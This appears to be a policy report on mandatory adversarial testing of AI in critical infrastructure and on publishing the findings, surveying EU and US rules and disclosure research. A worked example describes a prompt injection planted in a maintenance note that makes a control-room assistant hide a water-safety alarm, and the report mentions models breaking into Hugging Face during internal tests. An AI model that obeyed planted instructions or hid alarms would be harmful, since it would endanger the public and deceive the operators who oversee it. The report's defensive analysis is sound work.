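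Signatories also agree to publish summaries of their safety policies and model reports where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summaries describe the risk assessment and safeguards in general terms, and can leave out commercial secrets and details that would weaken security. These summaries are the closest EU equivalent to the public findings in the proposal, but each developer writes its own.

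The AI Office can also test a model itself under Article 92, to investigate systemic risks or to check compliance when the developer has not supplied enough information. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. The Act does not require the Office to publish the findings.

| | AI pressure controller | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial testing | Not expressly required | Required of the developer |
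| Outside testers | Not required | Expected under the Code, with exceptions |
| Published findings | None required | Developer's summary under the Code, where necessary |
| Who can test it officially | National authority | AI Office |
| Duties apply from | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2025 |

The Code focuses on dangers such as help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of human control. An evaluator could assess all of them without testing how the model behaves in a water utility's control room.

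The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access under Article 92. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. By December 2026, the Commission had held these powers for only four months, so it was too early to tell how strictly it would use them. The high-risk rules did not yet apply, so no authority could have penalised the developer of a pressure controller for breaking them.

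### Cybersecurity laws that also apply

The utility already has security duties under NIS2, the EU's 2022 directive on cybersecurity in important sectors. It must manage the risks to its computer systems, including those from suppliers, and check that its protections work. It must give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. Authorities can order essential organisations, including those identified as critical, to undergo regular security audits by an independent body. They can also order an organisation to publish aspects of its violations.

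NIS2 therefore gives authorities more power over the utility than the AI Act does. A national authority could ask an auditor to include the pressure controller, and the audit would cover the controller as the utility has connected it. But the directive does not specifically mention attacks on AI or require the auditor to act as an adversary, so an audit could examine passwords and network security without testing the AI.

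The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of digital products sold in the EU. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report weaknesses that attackers are actively exploiting. Most of the act's duties apply from 11 December 2027, including regular security testing and security updates. If a high-risk AI system meets this act's cybersecurity requirements, the amended AI Act treats it as also meeting those in Article 15. Some listed products, such as smart meter gateways, need an outside cybersecurity assessment even if the AI Act would let the developer assess itself. The list does not include pressure controllers.

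A voluntary European standard, ETSI EN 304 223, comes closer to the proposal. It sets basic security requirements for AI systems throughout their life. It calls for developers to test a system's security before release and for operators to test it before use, and recommends that both use independent testers with relevant skills. The water utility could write that recommendation into its purchase contract before the AI Act's high-risk rules apply.

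## What US law and voluntary programmes require

A water utility in Ohio could install the same AI pressure controller, and no federal rule appears to require the utility to let outside testers attack it. Some US sector rules require operators to check their own security, and a few call for simulated attacks, but the main ones do not single out AI. The federal AI programme is voluntary for developers and examines their models instead. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the federal approach to AI as relying largely on voluntary benchmarks and evaluations.

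### The sector rules that come closest

Water systems have some of the weakest rules. Under a 2018 law, a water system that serves more than 3,300 people must assess its risks, including those to its computers, every five years. It must certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that it has done the assessment, but it doesn't have to submit the assessment itself. In March 2023 the EPA told states to cover cybersecurity when they inspect water systems. Three states and two water industry groups sued, and the agency withdrew the instruction that October.

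CIP-010, one of the legally binding reliability standards for the high-voltage electricity grid, requires grid companies to check important control systems for vulnerabilities at least every 15 months. They must also actively probe the most critical systems at least every three years, either on a test copy or, with precautions, on the live system. A company can use its own staff for this work, and they might look for open network ports without ever trying to deceive an AI model.

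Pipeline rules are closer to the proposal. After a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline in 2021, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) issued directives to the most important operators. Each operator must have a plan for assessing its defences, using methods such as penetration tests and red-team exercises. An operator could include its leak-detection AI in such an exercise, but the directives don't require this. Operators can also use their own red teams, and the results go to the TSA rather than the public.

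In 2011, the Federal Reserve and another regulator issued guidance to banks on "model risk". It called for "effective challenge", meaning that competent people who did not build a model should look for its flaws and have enough influence to get them fixed. Those people could work for the bank. The guidance does not bind banks in the way a regulation does. Such validation can show that a fraud model has become inaccurate, but it need not include deliberate attempts to make the model err.

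Medical devices get the closest outside review. Since 2023, manufacturers of devices that can connect to the internet have had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) how they will keep those devices secure. FDA guidance recommends penetration tests and asks manufacturers to describe the testers' independence and expertise. Draft guidance from 2025 on AI devices also covers poisoned data and misleading inputs. But these duties apply only to manufacturers, so they don't require a hospital to test a device after connecting it to patient records and alarms.

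Extending an existing rule would probably be quicker than creating a new one. For example, the TSA could specify that red-team exercises must include any AI that can open or close a valve. The water sector has no comparable exercise to extend.

### The mandate that the 2023 order planned

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 came closer to a binding rule for operators. The order, preserved in AGORA's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, required developers of the largest models to report their red-team test results to the government. The threshold was 10^26 computing operations in training, ten times the EU's. The developers ran the tests and did not have to publish the results.

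The order also told the agencies responsible for each infrastructure sector to assess every year how AI could make failures and attacks more likely. The Department of Homeland Security had to write AI safety guidelines for operators. Federal officials then had 240 days to start work on making all or part of those guidelines mandatory.

The department published the guidelines in April 2024, so the 240 days ended in late December. In July 2024, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) reported that agencies were completing their tasks under the order on schedule. But President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the guidelines never became mandatory.

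In November 2024, the Department of Homeland Security published a voluntary framework that divided responsibility among cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. It encouraged developers to support independent assessments of models that posed heightened risks to infrastructure, and asked operators to monitor how their AI performed and share the results with developers. This division of work was sensible, since operators see failures that developers can't.

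### Executive Order 14409

The present programme began on 2 June 2026, when Trump signed an order whose text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It set up a voluntary review of the most capable models before release:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
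2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets that threshold.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners, who get early access partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

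The review measures how well a model can attack computer systems, not how well an operator's AI resists attack. The utility's pressure controller would never be reviewed, because it has no hacking ability to measure.

The order treats operators mainly as organisations that need help. CISA must make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The Treasury must set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators can voluntarily coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. A small utility could benefit a lot from both measures, but neither would show whether the utility's own AI can hide an alarm.

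The Congressional Research Service points out that the review will miss models if major developers decline to take part, if the government defines covered models narrowly, or if the review period is too short. It also warns that attackers may target the sensitive information the programme gathers in federal systems.

The government's powers go beyond this voluntary review. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours, according to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). The department restored Mythos 5 to selected partners on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. A control room that depended on Fable 5 would have lost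 it for 18 days, so the fallback that a test requires also helps protect against government decisions to restrict a model.

### The unpublished testing framework

The order gave officials until 1 August to design the review. A White House official told the technology site TNW that they finished on time (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026). On 4 August officials briefed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that leading developers had not seen the details before the meeting, and that companies without an invitation could struggle to decide whether to join a programme whose details they could not read.

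The White House had no plans to publish the framework, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. More than a month later, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other groups were still asking the president to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

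The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, accepted that the government should withhold details that could help someone carry out a cyberattack, but saw no reason to withhold the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. For years, the Federal Reserve similarly published the results of its bank stress tests but withheld its full models.

The government may also be publishing less about the tests it already runs. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests advanced models and has published evaluations of Chinese ones, including DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. In June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in the centre. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the administration about reports that it had ordered CAISI to stop publishing its findings. His letter (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026)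 supported the NSA's role but asked the government to let CAISI keep publishing where possible. He argued that its reports had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. By the same argument, published findings would help a utility choose between American models.

CAISI's agreements with developers never guaranteed public disclosure. The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the agency access to major new models before and after release but did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

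### What the senators and scientists want changed

Five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, wrote to the administration on 3 August. They called its handling of advanced models opaque, ad hoc and unpredictable. They asked which standards it applied, whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking, and how a company could challenge a decision. They also wanted Congress to put the process into law.

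Much of their letter is about competition. The senators feared that customers, including infrastructure operators, would turn to Chinese models if the government could withdraw American ones without notice. They cited the July break-in at Hugging Face, which the company had to investigate with a Chinese model because American models' refusals hindered the work. Clear public criteria would help with both problems, but they could make the process predictable without making the tests rigorous.

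Two days later, Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, raised a different gap when he asked about models that developers have not yet released (Office of Senator Banks, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026). The models that broke into Hugging Face were in an internal test at the time, so a review that starts up to 30 days before release could come too late to prevent such an incident.

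The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses on the NSA director's role in both helping to set the standard for covered models and deciding which models meet it. This arrangement leaves no outside expert who can catch a mistake. The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to assess the models. These centres work mainly for the government, under agreements that restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

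This would make the assessors more independent of AI companies than auditors hired by those companies, but less independent of the government, because the Defense Department funds them and the NSA is part of that department. The federation accepts that the extra step would take time and money but considers this manageable because the centres already have secure buildings and qualified staff.

The federation's second proposal, which matters more to operators, is for NIST to publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, based on what a partner does. The order has no such public criteria, so a utility can't tell whether it qualifies for early access or what it would have to improve.

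### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The accord's four layers are technical safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary but "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

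The Accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed some in early December with the administration's AI task force, whose chair is the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
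| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Make public a plan and schedule for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum company standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of its board meet and check compliance |

The auditors do not have to finish by any set date. A company could sign a contract on 31 December, receive no report for a year and still keep its promise. Each company also hires its own auditor, the arrangement that produced many false reports in Gujarat. Anthropic and OpenAI had brought in outside evaluators before these deadlines, so the promise may change practice more at the other four companies.

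The task force has also told developers to report incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The Accord remains voluntary, and Microsoft and Amazon, which rent cloud computing to many infrastructure operators, have not signed it.

### What the states make developers publish

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to describe any outside testing they do but does not require them to do it. Its strictest duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and earn over $500 million a year. Such a company must publish a safety framework that explains how it uses third parties to assess both catastrophic risks and its protections against them. Before releasing a new model, it must publish a summary of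 its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

A company could comply without any outsiders taking part, but it would have to disclose that. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The company can redact trade secrets and security details if it describes what kind of information it removed and why, and it must keep the unredacted version for five years.

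The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A weakness that could leave a small town without water for a week would usually fall below that threshold.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law, so the largest developers have similar duties to publish their safety frameworks. They must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

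California has twice come close to requiring audits of AI developers. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year, but the governor vetoed it. An early version of SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

New York's financial regulator has a stricter rule for operators. Banks and insurers with a state licence must generally have a penetration test every year, and the largest must also have independent audits of their cybersecurity. Qualified internal staff can do both the tests and the audits, and firms do not have to publish the results. Still, the regulator could ask banks to include AI in these tests without a new law.

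New York City has gone further, but only for hiring. Since 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools have had to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. These audits are mandatory, independent and public, but not adversarial. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The law lets employers decide whether their tools fall within its scope, so the researchers often could not tell whether a missing report was a violation. A testing rule for infrastructure could avoid this problem by having the supervisor keep the list of systems that must be tested.

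*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order from December 2025, set up a Justice Department team to contest state AI laws in court. The order can't repeal a state law by itself, so developers must comply with state laws unless a court or Congress intervenes.

### The bills in Congress

Five federal proposals would require some testing or review of advanced models or let the government block them. All five focus on developers. The details of the last three come from the newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

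| Proposal | Who would test | Main requirement or power |
|---|---|---|
| Secure A.I. Development Act (Warner) | The NSA | Developers give access 21 days before release |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | The Energy Department, with outside assessors where feasible | Developers take part in testing before release |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations | The government can block dangerous models, but the bill sets no binding federal safety standards |
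| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | The government can block models and require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Senator Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would make the voluntary review mandatory. Developers would have to give the NSA the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the software needed to run it. Those that didn't would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day, or about $36.5 million a year, which a leading AI company could easily afford. Before taking action, the attorney general would have to give the developer seven days to withdraw the model and provide access. A developer could therefore release a model early and,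 if caught, avoid the fine by complying within the seven days.

The bill would do more for operators than the other four. The NSA would open a secure test bed where infrastructure operators and their software suppliers could see how an unreleased model affects their systems. If the supplier of the water utility's control-room assistant planned to switch to a new model, the utility could first connect that model to a copy of its system and repeat its fixed set of attacks. The bill has no penalty for operators that don't use the test bed.

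Researchers could use the test bed, but the NSA could restrict what they publish to protect classified information or companies' proprietary information. A company that interpreted "proprietary" broadly could try to keep an embarrassing result secret. The bill would also create a public database of AI incidents that gives priority to those in critical infrastructure. Reporting would be voluntary, and the entries, like the CBEST reports, would leave out the names of those affected unless they agreed to be named.

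The NSA also has a potential conflict of interest, because it helps to fix software flaws but also uses them to spy on foreign targets. Government agencies already have a process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for their own use. Warner's bill would make them study whether that process suits flaws in AI. Until they had an answer, an operator could not be sure that the NSA would tell it about every flaw the agency found.

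A September 2025 bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would require the Energy Department to run a testing programme that includes red-team attacks at least as strong as those developers could expect in real use. A developer that released an advanced model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The department would give the developer a formal report on the results but would not have to publish it.

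The Congressional Research Service notes that another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, would also require evaluations of some AI systems before use. It mainly addresses discrimination rather than attacks.

By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of these proposals. The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals would leave stronger state laws in place. The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, so not until mid-2028 even if Congress passed it in January 2027.

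## What can be published without helping attackers

An operator that expects the public to read about a serious flaw has a stronger reason to fix it. Customers can complain, investors can ask what the repair will cost, and legislators can demand a deadline. But the same report may show attackers which operator is weak and where. What to publish depends on how much publicity speeds up repairs and how much it helps attackers. Researchers have measured both effects for ordinary software.

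### What disclosure does to patches and attacks

Someone who finds a flaw in a commercial program can publish it at once, tell only the vendor, or tell the vendor and publish after a deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives vendors 90 days.

Publicity seems to make vendors release patches sooner. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, a vendor with a 1% chance of releasing a patch each day would have a 26% chance of releasing it within 30 days. At 2.5% a day, the chance would be 53%.

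The blog Shape of Code (2016) made a simpler comparison using data that the same researchers had released. It plotted how long publicly and privately disclosed flaws from 2001 to 2003 stayed unpatched, and questioned the belief that publicity speeds repair. Severity may explain the conflict. If people report the worst flaws privately and vendors fix the worst flaws first, privately reported flaws will be fixed sooner even if publicity helps.

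Attackers also react to disclosure. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, found that flaws that were public and patched drew more attacks on average than flaws that were secret or still unpatched. When a vendor patched a flaw that nobody had publicised, attacks jumped and then gradually declined. A patch shows attackers what the vendor changed, and they can use that knowledge against anyone who has not installed it. Patching a flaw that was already public, however, reduced attacks.

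*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compared security flaws that their finders disclosed in full with flaws disclosed through a more limited process. Full disclosure made attacks start sooner, spread faster and reach more of the possible targets. The total volume of attacks did not change, according to a seminar summary from Temple University, but more came early, when fewer organisations would have had time to install a fix.

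Publishing working attack code before a patch exists is the hardest practice to defend. Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute analysed 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports that releasing the code early gave criminals a head start and did not make companies treat repairs as more urgent.

AI has since shortened the time an attacker needs to use a published description. In 2024, Richard Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois tested an AI agent based on GPT-4 on 15 known flaws. The agent exploited 87% of them when it had the public description and 7% when it did not. Newer models can turn a description into an attack sooner. They are also far better at finding flaws unaided, so secrecy now protects an unrepaired system for less time. Both changes make fast repair more important.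 The older estimates of how disclosure affects attacks may no longer hold, and nobody appears to have repeated those studies with attackers who use current AI.

Several operators may run the same AI product. If the invented water utility repairs its control-room assistant and then publishes the exact note that fooled it, attackers can try that note on every other operator that uses the product. The exact wording should stay confidential until those operators have a fix too.

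### The secrecy rules for American infrastructure

US law already restricts much of what a detailed test report would contain. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request a federal agency's records, but it has nine exemptions. One covers information that another law protects, as the FAST Act of 2015 does for the power grid's "critical electric infrastructure information" (CEII). Another covers law-enforcement records whose release could endanger someone's life or safety.

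The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the reliability of the high-voltage grid, treats information as secret as soon as the organisation submitting it claims that it is Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII). FERC checks the claim later, for instance when someone requests the document. A formal designation lasts up to five years, and FERC can renew it. Even after the designation lapses, the information stays secret until an official decides to release it.

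A 2002 law protects infrastructure information that companies voluntarily give the Department of Homeland Security and limits how regulators and courts can use it. An operator could exploit this protection by volunteering an embarrassing AI test report before anyone demanded it. A testing law should therefore make the report compulsory and state which parts the supervisor must publish.

### The fight over naming power companies

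The closest American precedent for publishing test findings is a long dispute about penalties. The industry-funded North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) enforces the grid's reliability standards under the oversight of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). When NERC penalises a company, it files a notice with FERC. From July 2010, the public notices on cybersecurity described the violation but called the company an "unidentified registered entity".

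Secure the Grid's *NERC Coverup Investigation Report* says that regulators had named violators before then. But the first notices under the cybersecurity standards date from that month, so the violators named earlier must have broken other standards.

FERC received its first request for a violator's withheld name in 2018. That August, after an appeal, it told the grid-security campaigner Michael Mabee that one violator was Pacific Gas and Electric, a large Californian utility. Mabee then asked for more than a thousand other names and records the answers in *COVERUP UPDATE* (2022).

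For each request, FERC staff asked whether the name, combined with details already public, would help someone plan an attack. The results could look arbitrary. On 6 July 2010, NERC had filed two notices about violations of the same standard, which covered staff training and access. In 2019 FERC released the name in one notice, Duke Energy, which had paid $5,000. In 2021 it refused to release the other name, although NERC had reported both violations as fixed more than ten years earlier.

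In August 2019, the staffs of FERC and NERC proposed to reverse what was public and what was confidential in violation notices. Under FERC's *Notice of White Paper* (2019), each new notice would give the company's name, the standard it broke and the penalty. Details of the violation, the repair and any remaining weakness would be confidential. NERC would file the notice only after the company had finished the repair.

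The staffs accepted that named companies might see more hackers scanning their systems and more phishing emails, but judged that a name and the title of a standard would not reveal enough for a focused attack. They also warned that, under the existing format, readers could sometimes work out a company's hidden name from small details and would then have both the name and the weakness.

The Joint Trade Associations (2019), a group of eight organisations representing utilities, power producers and large customers, objected that even the title of a standard could guide an attacker. A notice citing only the standard on "electronic security perimeters" would direct attackers to the company's firewalls. Some members had noticed more attempted attacks after their names were made public. Companies that studied the old notices to learn from one another's mistakes would also lose them.

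The associations added that publicity would not improve compliance, because companies had reported most of the violations themselves. A stronger objection is that companies may report fewer violations if they expect public criticism. That would matter less under an AI testing rule, since outside testers would find the flaws.

In *FERC Staff Proposes Risky Plan to Identify Utilities with Cybersecurity Violations* (2019), the law firm Morgan Lewis saw no benefit in the plan beyond a "name and shame" approach, but the Department of Energy (2019) generally supported the new format.

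In September 2020 the two staffs reversed themselves. They decided that naming violators could expose vulnerable systems to further attacks, and they also recommended ending the redacted notices. Tyson Slocum of the consumer group Public Citizen told Utility Dive that this was "a complete 180". The public had previously received descriptions of violations without the violators' names. It nearly got the names instead, but ended up with neither names nor descriptions.

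Mabee had sued FERC in November 2019, and a court ordered the commission to process 10 to 15 case files a month. FERC (2020) rejected one batch in April 2020 under both of the exemptions described above. By January 2022 it had released 141 names, fewer than one in ten, and withheld 1,349. Those totals were the same in January 2025, when Mabee was still asking the court to rule (Mabee, 2025, *Fifth Declaration of Michael Mabee*).

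Mabee's declaration argues that attackers gain little from learning a company's name. NERC already publishes a list of all 1,744 registered companies and what each one does, and the nuclear regulator names plants that break its rules. Mabee also notes that customers may pay a utility's penalty through their bills without knowing the penalty exists.

These are good arguments for releasing old names. They are weaker for new cases, because a notice of a recent violation shows attackers which company's defences were lacking, and the register does not. The trade associations had some evidence of harm, but they gave no figures, and more attempted attacks need not mean more successful ones. A fairer test would compare attacks on the 141 companies whose names were released with attacks on similar unnamed companies, but nobody appears to have done this.

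The dispute also shows why a regulator should settle the format before it publishes anything. Once the detailed descriptions were public, each name became more sensitive, and FERC could not take the descriptions back.

Since 2020 the public has had to rely mainly on pooled reports. FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) draws on confidential audits and names no company. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025* (2025) gives the FERC report's main result, that most of the audited companies' security processes met the standards but some risks remained.

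The next report, from October 2026, covers AI. According to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, auditors found AI tools increasingly embedded in networks that the cybersecurity standards cover. Companies generally controlled the tools' access to sensitive systems and information, but in different ways. As with Britain's anonymous CBEST reports, other companies can learn what to check from these findings, but customers can't learn anything about their own supplier.

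### Restaurant grades and surgeons' death rates

Other fields have published simple safety scores with the provider's name attached. In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced cards for restaurant windows showing a letter grade from the latest hygiene inspection. A score of at least 90 out of 100 earned an A. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores rose and customers began to respond to differences in hygiene. They estimated that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%.

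The health benefit later came into doubt. In 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader pointed out that a record salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades began, so admissions would have fallen anyway. Nearby counties that had not changed their grading showed the same drop. The grades did change inspection results, but that is weaker evidence of safety than a fall in admissions caused by the grades would have been. Scores also bunched at 90, the lowest A, which suggests that some inspectors rounded up.

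Heart surgery in New York shows a more harmful response. Around 1990 the state began to publish death rates after bypass operations, adjusted for how ill the patients were. The adjusted rate fell from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992, an apparent success. But the adjustment could not account for everything a surgeon knew about a patient, so surgeons could still improve their scores by avoiding the riskiest cases.

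In 2003, David Dranove and colleagues used national records of elderly patients to compare New York and Pennsylvania, which had a similar scheme, with other states. After publication began, hospitals shifted operations towards healthier patients, and sicker patients had worse outcomes. In a separate survey of Pennsylvania heart surgeons, 63% said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients.

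An operator could game an AI grade in similar ways. It could keep the alarm assistant out of the test, or raise the assistant's score by making it ignore every maintenance note. The supervisor should therefore choose which system is tested, and the report should state how well the assistant still did its normal work. A letter grade would not show which system was tested or how well it still worked. A short account takes longer to read, but using the same headings for every operator lets readers compare the results on the same points.

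### One finding in four versions

In *No Safety Without Standards*, Lee (2024) suggests considering tiered reporting for AI red-teaming, in which a central body would receive the results and a record of the repairs.

Testers plant an instruction in a maintenance note at the water utility, and the control-room assistant hides a low-chlorine alarm in 14 of 40 attempts (35%). The utility then moves its serious alarms to a separate screen that the assistant cannot alter. The testers try another 120 times, and staff can see the alarm every time. This puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 2.5% for the kind of attack they tried.

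| Reader | What the reader gets | What stays out | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | The exact note, logs of all 160 attempts, the product version, the cause and proof of the repair | Nothing | At once |
| Other operators of the product | The product version, the type of attack, a harmless check they can run and the fix | The utility's name, its network details and the exact note | Within days |
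| Public | The utility's name, the possible harm, the results and the repair | The product's name, the exact note and network details | After the repair, or at a fixed deadline |
| Readers of sector statistics | "Of 30 control-room assistants tested this year, 9 could hide a safety alarm. Operators fixed 7 within 90 days." | Names and sites | Once a year |

The vendor and the developer would also need the exact note, because they may be able to fix the product for everyone, but not a map of the utility's network.

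The public version could read:

> In March, independent testers spent 15 days attacking an AI system that helps our control-room staff interpret alarms. Someone who could edit routine records, but could not enter the control room, hid a water-safety alarm in 14 of 40 attempts. We now show these alarms on a separate screen. In 120 further attempts in June, staff saw every alarm. The AI system itself may still make mistakes. The testers did not examine the system that forecasts demand.

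An attacker could learn from this that the utility uses AI in its control room, which may be new information. It also mentions a general method, planting instructions in records, but security researchers have already described that in detail. It omits the product, the wording and the route into the records, and the utility has already closed the most dangerous path. For most operators, this is a reasonable tradeoff. A supervisor could withhold the utility's name if the AI system's existence were secret, but should have to record the reason.

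### Who redacts, and how long to wait

The operator knows which details are dangerous, but it may also want to hide embarrassing ones, so it should propose redactions and the supervisor should decide. Each redaction could expire after a set period, with the information becoming public automatically unless the supervisor gives a new reason to withhold it. FERC's five-year limit is meant to do the same, but it achieves little if information stays secret after the limit passes.

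Delaying publication until a flaw is repaired protects the operator's customers, but it can also reward slow repairs. Under the 2019 proposal, NERC would have filed notices only after the repair, so a company could have postponed bad publicity by postponing the work. A fixed deadline, such as 90 days, would prevent this. If the flaw were still open on that date, the supervisor could order the operator to switch off the affected function before the findings were published.

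Some operators will be unable to do that safely, because they lack a fallback or because only the developer can make the repair. Naming them would point attackers to an unrepaired weakness. The supervisor could instead count them as overdue in the sector statistics and give their names to legislators in confidence, as the nuclear regulator does with its classified report. That keeps some pressure on operators, though less than publicity would.

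### When a public account is too vague

A reader can test a public account by asking whether a badly defended operator could have published the same words. The statement "We completed an independent AI security test and are addressing the findings" fails because it would be true after almost any result. The official certificate that a European bank receives after a simulated attack also fails, because it need not contain any findings.

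The utility's account passes, since a town council could use it to ask why routine records could affect a safety alarm and why the repair took three months. An insurer could ask when the utility will test its forecasting system. A hospital that depends on the water could check whether its own alarm software reads notes that outsiders can edit. The following year, anyone could see whether the same kind of attack worked again.

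A published account makes these questions possible if it states five facts: the function at risk, the worst result the testers achieved, the access they needed, the status of the repair, and what they did not test. It can omit the vendor's name or round the success rate to "about a third" and still be useful. If it omits the worst result or the status of the repair, the public cannot tell a minor fault from a serious one, and the operator faces little more pressure than if nothing had been published.

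## The case for and against making the tests compulsory

A water utility with a weak alarm assistant has little reason to volunteer for a test whose worst result it must publish. The American power grid once relied on voluntary reliability standards. On 14 August 2003, a software bug silenced the alarms in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, and staff took more than an hour to realise it. The failures that followed cut off power to about 50 million people in the US and Canada. An official task force put the cost to the US alone at $4 billion to $10 billion. FirstEnergy had broken several of the reliability standards but faced no legal penalty because they were voluntary. Congress passed a law to make such standards binding only in 2005, after the disaster. Nobody can know whether binding standards would have prevented the blackout.

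### Why operators might test too little

Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) argued that security often fails because the people who could protect a system do not bear the loss when it breaks. Suppose an attack through a utility's AI would cost the utility €2 million and its customers €20 million. A test that cut the yearly chance of such an attack by one percentage point would be worth €220,000 a year in total, but only €20,000 to the utility. If the utility had to pay €100,000 a year for testing, it would lose money.

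Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet has applied similar reasoning to AI developers. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* says the market rewards companies for building more capable systems quickly, and concludes that regulation should create equally strong incentives for safety.

Anderson also saw a lemons problem in security products. Buyers cannot tell which products are secure, so sellers have little reason to make theirs secure. A large bank can hire its own experts before it buys, but a small water company usually has to trust the vendor.

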